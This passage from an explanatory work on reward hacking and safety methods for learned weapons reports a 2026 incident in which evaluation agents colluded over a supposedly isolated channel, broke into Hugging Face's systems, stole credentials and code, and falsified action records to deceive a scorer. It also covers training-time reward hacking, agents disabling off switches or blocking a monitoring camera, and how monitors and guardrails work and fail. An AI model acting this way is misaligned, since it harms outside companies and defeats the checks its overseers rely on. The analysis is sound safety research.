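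In July 2026 agents broke the rules of a test and harmed a real company. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see their full ability. In each task, the agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the *flag*. Retrieving the flag is a proxy for having done the hacking. Under the instructions, an agent could use only the intended weakness and would fail if it got the flag in another way.

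Some tasks were impossible because the weakness gave no route to the flag. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and that about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had often cheated in METR's tests of ability.

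According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator access to a cluster of its computers, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also copied four private code repositories. The intrusion was a means to their goal. A week earlier, agents in the same kind of test had kept a shared service inside OpenAI so busy that it stopped working, but that outage was a side effect, since it helped none of them.

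Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That fits the crate robot, which broke the glass only when it was in the way. METR later found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, which contradicts Fortune's report that the models may not have considered their work cheating. They joined in because they expected the attack to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

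#### What the agents were after

Early reports described the agents as stealing test answers, and OpenAI's report still describes them as looking for solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had discovered how to work out the flag for any task, so they already had what they needed. METR's account better explains why they continued after that.

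The agents could have submitted those flags at once and received a perfect score. They didn't because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine the record of their actions and fail anyone who had cheated. They attacked a company to learn how to fool that check, but OpenAI had not set one up.

Nobody could have predicted this from the real scoring rule alone, because the agents acted on their own beliefs about the score, which the boat in CoastRunners could not form. Some agents tried to change the record they thought the scorer would read. Of the agents METR examined, at least 20% showed a clear interest in doing this, and about 7% falsified small parts of the record, apparently to test the method. In the cases METR saw, the agents meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

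In the earlier example of the radar sites, these agents would be closest to the drone that pursues its score. But under their prompt, using another route meant failure, so satisfying the scorer was also part of their stated goal. Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, to get information for the other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that unless it had nothing to lose. Some of them did think they had nothing to lose, because they had already seen a flag by improper means and expected the scorer to disqualify them.

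METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that Sol sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. The broad account is probably still right, because much of it is based on messages left by the agents under investigation, but the more detailed claims about motive are less certain.

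#### What earlier rewards had taught them

The agents were not being trained with rewards during the ExploitGym tests, so the attack alone shows only what they would do. The evidence about what training had taught them comes from OpenAI's review of earlier training runs.

In one run, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not read. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website did not let it set one. The agent explored the computer, gained full control of it, changed the time, and also received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. Tampering with systems outside the task also became more common in the run where OpenAI measured it. Unauthorised messages stayed about as frequent, but the more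 serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

Impossible tasks are so harmful in training because the learning rule compares each attempt's return with the average. Suppose a task can't be done honestly, and one attempt in 100 earns a point by cheating. The average return is 0.01, so the update weights the actions in the successful attempt by 0.99 and those in each honest attempt by −0.01, which reinforces only cheating. If honest work instead succeeds half the time and the agent still cheats in one attempt out of 100, there are about 50 honest successes for every cheat. Each success counts equally, so training mostly strengthens honest work. A few impossible tasks can therefore teach an agent to cheat when thousands of solvable ones would not.

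Impossible tasks also led to the behaviour in the July tests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and an agent that keeps working on a task it cannot solve honestly has only dishonest methods left.

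Prompts still had a large effect on what these models did. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would break into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate dropped more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. Those additions don't alter the network, so, as with inoculation prompting, a different prompt might bring the behaviour back.

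OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and it is more credible because it goes against the company's interest. But nobody trained a second copy of the model without the faulty rewards, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training produced the behaviour. Cheating could have risen partly because the model was becoming more capable. Still, the review identifies specific episodes in which the training program rewarded the agent for doing something it shouldn't have. In Anthropic's experiment, a model that learned to cheat at code also began to sabotage it, which makes it more believable that misbehaviour learned this way could spread.

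### Playing a leader in a nuclear crisis

In war, a model given a national goal might escalate to reach it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. He reports sophisticated strategic behaviour. Some results supported Cold War theories, including Thomas Schelling's ideas about commitment, Herman Kahn's framework for escalation and Robert Jervis's work on how opponents misread each other, while others challenged parts of strategic theory.

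These were finished commercial models that were given their goal as text, and the simulation did not train them with rewards. They may also have been playing a part. A model trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy may produce what a leader in such writing would say, and its agreement with Schelling could come from training on his work. Payne himself wants researchers to calibrate simulations of this kind against known patterns of human reasoning.

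There is evidence that a model's role affects its behaviour. In Masumori and Ikegami's survival experiment, GPT-4o attacked its rival far less often when the prompt called the situation a game. In ODCV-Bench, an agent's honesty depended on whether it was preparing a paper or a grant renewal. A model's conduct as an imaginary president is therefore weak evidence of how it would act as a planner on a general's staff, where it could behave better or worse.

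The objection is limited, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in an exercise. They knew they were taking a test, and their reasoning referred constantly to a scorer, but they could still do harm because their tools reached systems outside the test.

### Learned means and available means

Testing whether a reward taught a harmful method requires comparing the same model under different training. El and Zou did this, and their results support the claim that rewarding persuasion can teach some deception, though the effects are small and one went the other way. Anthropic's cheating experiment is stronger evidence that rewards can teach harmful methods. OpenAI's review falls between the two in strength. It follows a model through training and finds rewarded misconduct, but doesn't compare it with the same model under different training.

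ODCV-Bench shows only that many models will break rules to reach a goal stated in a prompt. Payne's simulation is even less direct evidence, because the harm in it was fictional. The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest evidence that such conduct can occur outside the laboratory, but we could infer little about reward from it without OpenAI's review of the training.

The two kinds of evidence raise different problems for anyone who uses a language model to plan drone missions. The engineers may never write a reward function, only an instruction such as "destroy the ten radar sites by nightfall", which they can't check by adding up points, as one could for Hamilton's drone. The model will also have habits from its training by another company, which rewarded it for office work and programming. If some of those training tasks were impossible, it may have learned to look for a way round the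 rules when the permitted methods fail. The radar mission would also be impossible by permitted methods if only seven of the ten sites were lawful targets.

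## Ways to keep destructive means from paying

If only seven of the ten radar sites are lawful targets, the drone's designers want it to destroy only those seven, even though its reward may count all ten. They can cap the harm it does on average, penalise changes to its surroundings, or have it treat its written reward as incomplete. They can also reward only the steps that a person approves, or add a separate system that blocks forbidden actions. Each method relies on measuring or predicting something, which is usually the hard part for a weapon.

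### A limit on average harm

In constrained reinforcement learning, the simulator produces a cost as well as a reward. For a weapon, the cost might be the number of people harmed who were not targets. Write J_R(π) for the average return of a policy π, J_C(π) for its average cost per mission, and d for the limit the designer sets. Training then tries to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Many algorithms do this with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ (lambda), which works as an adjustable price on each unit of cost. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form:

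max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The program alternates between improving the policy at the current price and changing the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

Here η (eta) is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy does more harm than the limit allows and falls when it does less. This adjusts the penalty automatically, whereas the warehouse engineers had to calculate how large a penalty would protect the glass. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the program usually also trains a *cost critic*, a network that estimates how much cost will follow from each situation. Training can then discourage the particular actions that lead to more cost than expected.

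*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves what the multiplier can guarantee. Each update raises λ by at least η times the excess cost, so over K updates the average excess is at most

(λ_K − λ₀) / (ηK)

Suppose η is 0.01 and λ rises from 0 to 5 over 10,000 updates. The average cost has then exceeded the limit by at most 0.05. That bound is too loose if the limit is 0.01 people per mission, because it allows an average of up to 0.06. If λ is still 5 after a million updates, the bound falls to 0.0005.

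However, the guarantee covers only the average. A limit of 0.01 people harmed per mission allows ten people to be harmed in a thousand missions, whether one in each of ten missions or all ten in a single mission. Only the reward determines which of these a policy learns. If one mission in a thousand offers a valuable radar beside a house with ten people inside, a policy that destroys both can stay within the limit.

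*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* also shows that, once training settles, λ is above zero only if the policy's cost equals the limit d. So when the limit restrains the policy, the policy does exactly as much harm as the designer allowed, with no safety margin.

Tests of these algorithms usually measure averages too. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark, calls a policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25. A policy that had zero cost in 112 episodes and a cost of 190 in each of the other 16 would average just under 24 and pass. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) report meeting the budget for mean cost in all six of their settings. They also report higher reward and lower cost than a human baseline in several settings of the HASARD benchmark. These results are good, but they don't show how bad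 the worst episodes were. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) notes that a limit on the expected number of failures is weaker than a requirement that the agent reach its goal with probability 1.

Designers could instead limit the probability that a mission harms anyone. But a limit of one in a thousand would still allow the attack on the house, and the limit would be the same whether ten people were inside or a hundred. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies limits state by state, so that safety in one situation can't offset harm in another. Designers could also set d to zero. If the policy can't avoid all harm, λ then keeps rising until the reward for the mission hardly matters and the policy learns not to attack, which would be the right result for some missions.

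All these versions require a simulator that counts the people harmed. Their multipliers also stop adjusting when training ends, so if real towns are more crowded than the simulated ones, the policy will harm more people than d allows.

### A penalty for changing what is possible

A designer can penalize only the harms she has thought of. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a general penalty called *attainable utility preservation*. It uses the ordinary reward R, a "do nothing" action ∅, and some extra reward functions, which can be random. The agent learns how well it could pursue each extra reward, without trying to earn it, so that it can detect when an action would greatly change what it could achieve.

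Write Q_i(s, a) for the return the agent could get under extra reward i after taking action a in situation s. The penalty is the sum

P(s, a) = Σᵢ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent trains on

R(s, a) − k P(s, a) / Σᵢ Q_i(s, ∅)

where k sets how cautious it is. Suppose there are three extra rewards, worth 10, 8 and 6 if the agent does nothing. If it shoves a box into a corner, it can no longer move the box out, and the three are worth 10, 2 and 0. The penalty is 12 out of 24, so with k at 0.67 the shove costs about 0.34 points. Nobody has had to tell the agent that boxes in corners are bad.

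Turner and colleagues tested their new method in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect the agent had to avoid. In order, these were trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The agent usually earned 1 point for reaching a goal, and a hidden score subtracted 2 points if it caused the side effect. An ordinary learner failed the first three tests, while the full version of the new method passed all five.

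The method worked with 30 random extra rewards, and a simpler version needed only five in the crate test. The researchers take this as evidence that an agent that stays able to pursue almost any goal tends to stay able to pursue the right one. But the full version planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. The version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only the next step and missed most of the effect of a shutdown one step later.

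#### What to compare with

The penalty measures change, so the designer has to choose what to compare the present with. An agent penalised for any difference from the *starting state* is penalised even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. In the gridworld with the pallet, such an agent stopped the pallet from reaching the person, because its arrival would have counted as a change.

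The agent could instead compare the present with the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. In the vase test, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken. An agent using this baseline rescued the vase, received its point, and put the vase back on the belt to break, because an intact vase kept adding to the agent's penalty. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalised for a rescue only once.

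The researchers penalise gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids shutdown gains the ability to pursue almost any goal. When they penalised only losses, the agent disabled its off switch.

#### When the task is destruction

A drone that destroys a radar site is meant to change its surroundings drastically. Suppose the strike alone produces a scaled penalty of 0.30, and a strike that also flattens the house next door produces 0.33. If destroying the radar is worth 1 point, the drone will attack only if the penalty's weight, k, is below about 3.3 (1/0.30). At that value, destroying the house lowers the drone's score by only 0.1 points, so it will destroy the house whenever sparing it would lose more than that, for example through a slow detour. Raising k to protect the house would stop the drone from attacking the radar.

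A designer could avoid this by comparing each strike with the least damaging strike that would still destroy the radar. Destroying the radar would then add nothing to the penalty, and k could be as large as necessary. But somebody would have to work out the least damaging strike for every target, which is most of the problem the designer wanted the penalty to solve.

The penalty has two further problems. First, it measures the drone's own abilities, so the loss of a school counts only if it affects something the drone could do. If the extra rewards are random, harming a person could be penalised no more than damaging a parked car. Second, the baseline of "doing nothing" may itself be deadly, because a missile in flight that does nothing flies on until it hits something.

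The method suits a reconnaissance robot or a supply truck better than a weapon. For weapons, it might help protect things unrelated to the target, such as bridges along the route, as long as the extra rewards involve them.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with certain conditions in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat that reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and should trust it only in conditions like those she considered. Their method needs the written reward, a model of the training environment, and a range of possible true rewards.

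They describe rewards as weighted sums of features, such as how many squares of grass or dirt the robot crosses. Write w̃ for the weights the designer wrote and w for the weights she might really have meant. Write φ̃ for the average feature counts a robot would produce in training if it followed w̃. The method assumes that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

so a designer is more likely to write weights that lead to good results in training. The number β (beta) represents how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w.

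If the training environment has no lava, the lava count in φ̃ is zero. The weight on lava then has no effect on how well the robot does in training, so the written reward gives no evidence about that weight. The robot should conclude that lava might be harmless, deadly or very good.

Suppose the written reward subtracts 1 point per step and doesn't mention lava. A direct path takes 5 steps, including two on lava, and a path around the lava takes 9. A robot that takes the reward literally scores the direct path at −5 and the detour at −9, so it walks through the lava. A robot that also considers that each lava step might add −10 or +10 points finds that the direct path could be worth −25, −5 or +15, while the detour is worth −9 in every case. If it chooses the path with the best worst case, it takes the detour.

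Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Their robot crossed lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It also did better when lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to another, and in that case it preferred targets on which both sensors agreed.

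In harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a label. The method still worked well when the designer based the reward directly on those numbers, but it did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the robot that followed the written reward literally. The researchers attribute their own method's poorer result instead to the labels not being a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, which made it harder for the robot to work out which rewards fitted the designer's and how unsure to be about them. The classifier version is the most like a drone whose reward depends on an image recogniser. If the recogniser labels a church dome as a radar, the drone may not detect that its situation is unfamiliar.

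Inverse reward design would help in the earlier radar example, where none of the simulated sites had people nearby. The drone would treat the presence of people as something its designers hadn't considered, and would avoid sites with people nearby if it planned for the worst case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot's caution would also make it avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. In the example above, it would take the detour even if the strange red squares were worth 10 points each. Battlefields are full of things that no simulator contained, so a cautious drone might rarely attack, and an enemy could protect a radar by covering it with something odd. For an attack drone, wrongly holding fire is usually better than wrongly attacking, but that might not be true for a system that has to shoot down incoming missiles.

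What counts as caution also depends on what the robot compares its plans with. If it compares each plan with staying still, it stops when it is unsure, which an aircraft can't do. In the researchers' trials, comparing plans with typical behaviour in training worked best. They think this was because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

The original method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features and requires the robot to solve a planning problem repeatedly, so it would be hard to use in a large simulator. In a follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot asks the designer questions. This version assumes only that the robot can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the true reward. When a drone is unsure and still has a link to its operator, asking is probably the better response.

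### Rewarding steps that a person approves

Hamilton's imaginary drone gained only from the strikes that followed its shot at the communications tower, not from the shot itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this kind of plan *multi-step reward hacking* because it needs at least two steps. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, removes the incentive for such plans even if nobody can recognise them. It is related to the myopia that Cohen and colleagues discussed.

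Under MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), training ignores later rewards and scores each action by its immediate reward plus an approval:

r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be, made before anyone sees the result. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer understands why each step is a good idea. A drone trained with MONA would get no credit for shooting the tower, because the later strikes don't count toward that step's score and no sensible overseer would approve the shot.

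#### The three experiments

In two of the experiments, Farquhar and colleagues trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them, but not for covering difficult cases. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very easy tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on proper tests the researchers had kept back.

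The second task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote the application, then decided using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

The ordinary agent learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of the rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally, but described an English teacher with identical finances as a worrying case. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's performance dropped sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

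In the third experiment, an agent on a grid earned 1 point for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. If delivering one block takes 10 steps, and obstructing the camera's view and then delivering two takes 25, the honest plan returns 0.90 and the dishonest one 1.75. An agent with a long enough planning horizon obstructed the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

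#### What it costs

MONA doesn't prevent harm that a system can do in a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that checks for the expected tests and prints the expected answers. A drone could destroy a radar and the house beside it by dropping one bomb, which is also a single step, so preventing that harm would depend on the overseer noticing the house.

The approval must also be independent of results. In one trial, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and the hack returned. This rules out the shortcut of simulating the rest of the mission and approving whatever turns out well.

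The biggest drawback is weaker performance. An agent trained this way won't learn a good plan if its overseer can't see why the plan is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant. Falco won with head-on shots that human pilots learn to avoid, and an overseer who judged each turn by how pilots usually fly might have stopped it from learning them.

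Lockheed Martin's agent chose among its policies ten times a second, far too often for a human overseer to approve each choice. Engineers could group the choices into longer steps for the overseer to approve, but then more can go wrong within a step. They could also train a model to predict the overseer's approval, but its predictions would be another proxy reward.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think people can still find and correct reward hacks. The case for it looks stronger for weapons, because a hack might not be found until after a strike. But two of the three experiments had only two steps and the third used a toy problem, so they give little indication of how much fighting ability a military agent would lose with MONA.

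### A simple system that takes over

The methods described so far change what an agent learns or how it plans. Run-time assurance instead checks the commands of the pilot, whether human or software, and its best-known success involved a human pilot.

In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

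A system of this kind has a *monitor*, which watches the aircraft and its commands, and a *backup controller*, which performs a simple rescue manoeuvre. The monitor must check whether the manoeuvre would still work if it started now, because by the time the aircraft reaches a limit it may be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall but is certain to. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 125 metres to stop, so the monitor has to act at least that far away.

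The monitor doesn't need information about how the pilot or the policy makes decisions, so engineers can replace a neural network with a bigger one without verifying the monitor again. They do have to verify the monitor itself, and Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" A common answer is to keep the monitor and the manoeuvre simple enough to prove correct.

Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Auto GCAS has a strong record of preventing these crashes. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved.

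If a monitor interferes too often, pilots may switch it off. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, says the system should activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, report a design that, in simulation, had no needless activations and avoided 99.88% of ground collisions, or all but about 12 in 10,000.

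#### Tests on the X-62A

The most recent flight results come from the X-62A, the jet whose AI pilots had to follow safety rules before they met a human opponent. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted it with a monitor that takes control gradually. For a minimum altitude, the safety measure is a single subtraction:

h = altitude − minimum altitude

The software predicts what would happen if the jet began a level turn through 180 degrees. Write m for the smallest value of h during that predicted turn. The command that reaches the aircraft is then

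(1 − b) × pilot's command + b × backup command, with b = e^(−cm)

where c is a positive constant. When the margin m is zero, b is 1 and the backup has full control. If c were 0.01 per foot, the backup would have 37% of the control at a margin of 100 feet and less than 1% at 500.

In September 2024 the team flew 14 test points in five flights and told the pilot to try to break the limits. In one test he pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the jet stayed between them. In others he turned hard toward a *geofence*, a boundary the jet may not cross, and the software turned the jet away.

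The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than in the researchers' simple model. Near the altitude floor, the jet also bounced gently as the pilot and the software gave opposing commands. These faults are small, but they show that a proof about a model applies to the aircraft only as far as the model is accurate.

A person flew the jet in all of these tests. A learned policy might push against the limits in ways a test pilot wouldn't. It could also come to rely on the monitor if engineers train the two together, for example by diving as hard as possible because the software always pulls up. If they train the policy without the monitor, it won't have learned what to do when the monitor intervenes. Hobbs and colleagues say that how to combine the two properly in training is an open research problem. They also warn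 that a monitor adds parts that can fail or be attacked.

#### Why altitude is easy and civilian status is not

Instruments measure altitude many times a second. The laws of motion predict it for the next few seconds, and a pilot or a program can correct it by pulling up. Afterwards, engineers can compare the instrument readings with radar to check whether the monitor was right.

Whether someone is a civilian depends on what he is doing and why, and sometimes on what he did earlier. No instrument measures this. A man carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer, and a soldier who surrenders becomes someone the drone may not attack, even if he is still in uniform. No equation can predict a person's status five seconds ahead. There is also no margin that shrinks gradually as the weapon gets closer to a mistake.

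A monitor would therefore need an image recogniser, and even a good one can fail badly where civilians greatly outnumber fighters. Suppose a drone observes 990 civilians and 10 fighters, and its recogniser correctly identifies 99% of the civilians and 95% of the fighters. It will label about 9.9 civilians and 9.5 fighters as fighters, so slightly more than half of the people it clears for attack will be civilians. The recogniser is also a large neural network, so the monitor is no longer simple enough to prove correct.

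Monitors can still enforce limits that involve only place, time and number. A geofence could stop a weapon from firing outside a set area, a clock could switch it off after an hour, and a counter could limit it to seven strikes. The software could also hold fire if it detects any person near the target, since detecting a person is easier than deciding who the person is. These limits would prevent many mistakes, though a geofence doesn't affect whom the weapon hits inside the area.

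### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed going further and checking every attack against the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. His *ethical governor* sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and it uses written constraints based on those laws and rules. He described it in a 2007 technical report and in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009).

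The governor allows an attack only if no constraint forbids it and at least one rule calls for it. It then estimates the harm to civilians and their property, and looks for a combination of weapon and aiming point that keeps this harm in proportion to the target's military importance. If it finds no such combination, it blocks the attack. The backup action is to hold fire, which is much easier than recovering a jet from a dive, at least until the weapon has launched.

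Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype in simulation, including a case in which fighters had gathered in a cemetery. A simulator can give the governor correct labels for both, but on a battlefield the weapon's sensors and recogniser would have to supply them. The demonstrations therefore tested the governor's reasoning about rules, but not whether a weapon could label what it senses correctly.

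Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, objected that robots' sensors could not reliably tell fighters from civilians. He added that better sensors would not be enough, because there is no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. The law mostly defines civilians as people who are not combatants. Sharkey also argued that nobody has a measure for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, so the governor's calculation of proportion would rest on made-up numbers.

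*Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) gives the example of a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running toward it.

Arkin replied that the governor only needs to do better than soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a soldier would shoot first. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but finding out whether a robot would do better would require comparing the error rates of robots and soldiers in the same conditions. Holding fire in doubt also helps only if the recogniser assigns low confidence to doubtful cases. The classifier in Lavaland sometimes labelled lava as the target. If a recogniser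 labels a child with a toy gun as a "fighter" with high confidence, the governor will apply its rules correctly and allow the attack.

Image recognition has improved greatly since 2007, so Sharkey's objection about sensors is weaker now. His objections about definitions and proportion don't depend on technology and still seem right. The governor is most convincing for rules that someone can write as a list, such as the coordinates of hospitals the weapon must never attack.

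### The methods compared

| Method | Failure it addresses | What it depends on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Known harm that raises the return | A simulator that counts the harm | Rare disasters within the average |
| Attainable utility preservation | Side effects nobody listed | A harmless way to do nothing | Damage next to a target, when the task is destruction |
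| Inverse reward design | Situations the designer didn't foresee | Knowing what the designer considered | New things that a classifier labels as familiar |
| MONA | Harmful steps that pay off only later | An overseer who can judge each step | Harm in a single step |
| Run-time assurance | Crossing a measurable limit, for any reason | Good sensors and a backup manoeuvre | Anything sensors can't measure |
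| Ethical governor | Attacks that written rules forbid | Correct labels for people and places | Mistaken labels and questions of judgement |

Goal misgeneralisation affects the methods differently, though the table doesn't list it as a separate failure. Constrained training, attainable utility preservation and MONA mainly change the score, and a policy can learn the wrong goal even from a perfect score. If every simulated radar had trucks beside it, a drone trained with a strict cost limit might still attack trucks. A geofence would at least confine the drone's attacks to one area, whatever goal it had learned.

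Designers can combine several methods, but the benefit depends on whether the methods fail independently. Suppose a trained drone attempts a forbidden strike in one mission out of 100, and a monitor blocks 95% of such attempts. If the drone's errors and the monitor's errors are independent, a forbidden strike gets through once in 2,000 missions. But if both use the same camera and recogniser, an image that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the other, and the rate could be close to one in 100.

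## Testing learned weapons, and what the rules require

Engineers can find out how often a drone and its monitor make the same mistake only by testing the finished weapon.

### Why a mistake costs more in a weapon

When OpenAI's boat circled its lagoon, the researchers lost some computer time and could restart the race, but a strike on the wrong building can't be undone. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who doubted Colonel Hamilton's story, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the damage also depends on how long a faulty weapon can continue before a person corrects it. An operator who approves each shot will probably stop after the first one goes wrong, but an autonomous weapon with the same fault can keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition or someone manages to switch it off.

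Scharre was also concerned that every copy of a weapon can have the same fault. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of mistaking a certain farm vehicle for a rocket launcher. On average, ten of them will make the mistake. If 1,000 drones run the same policy, and there is a 1% chance that this policy makes the same mistake, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no drone makes it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

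Because the drones are copies, engineers who find the fault can repair all of them with one update. But in a mass attack, all 1,000 could fire before anyone had looked at the first wreck.

Automated weapons made serious errors before any of them learned from rewards. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. The system had classified both aircraft as missiles. People had written its classification rules by hand, so engineers could read them afterwards to find out what had gone wrong, whereas a neural network has no such list of rules to read.

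### From the simulator to the field

Drone racing has produced one of the best results for a policy trained in simulation. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a small quadcopter called Swift with a reward for progress towards the next gate and a penalty for crashing. They then flew the real drone, measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and added those errors to the simulator for further training. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

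Swift lost ten races, four after hitting a gate and four after hitting the opponent's drone. The researchers also warned that its vision system relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting that human pilots handle easily could make it fail.

Kaufmann and colleagues could narrow the gap between simulation and reality because they could measure the real track. Weapon designers usually can't take measurements in the enemy's town before they train a drone. They can instead randomly vary the simulator's weather, lighting and buildings, hoping that the real town will resemble one of the variations. The CoinRun results suggest that this works well for features the engineers think to vary. If nobody thinks to include laundry hanging across a street, for example, the drone will first encounter it in the field.

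### Opponents that search for a weakness

Unlike the weather, an enemy tries to make a drone fail. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when an opponent can practise against a fixed policy. They took simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play, stopped them from learning any further, and trained new opponents against them, with a reward for winning.

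In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground and lay in odd positions, often without touching the runner, and the runner fell over too. The new blocker won 86% of its games with less than 3% as much training as the runner, while an ordinary blocker won 47%. When the researchers hid the new blocker's position from the runner, the runner won almost every game, which showed that it had been losing because seeing the blocker disrupted its movements.

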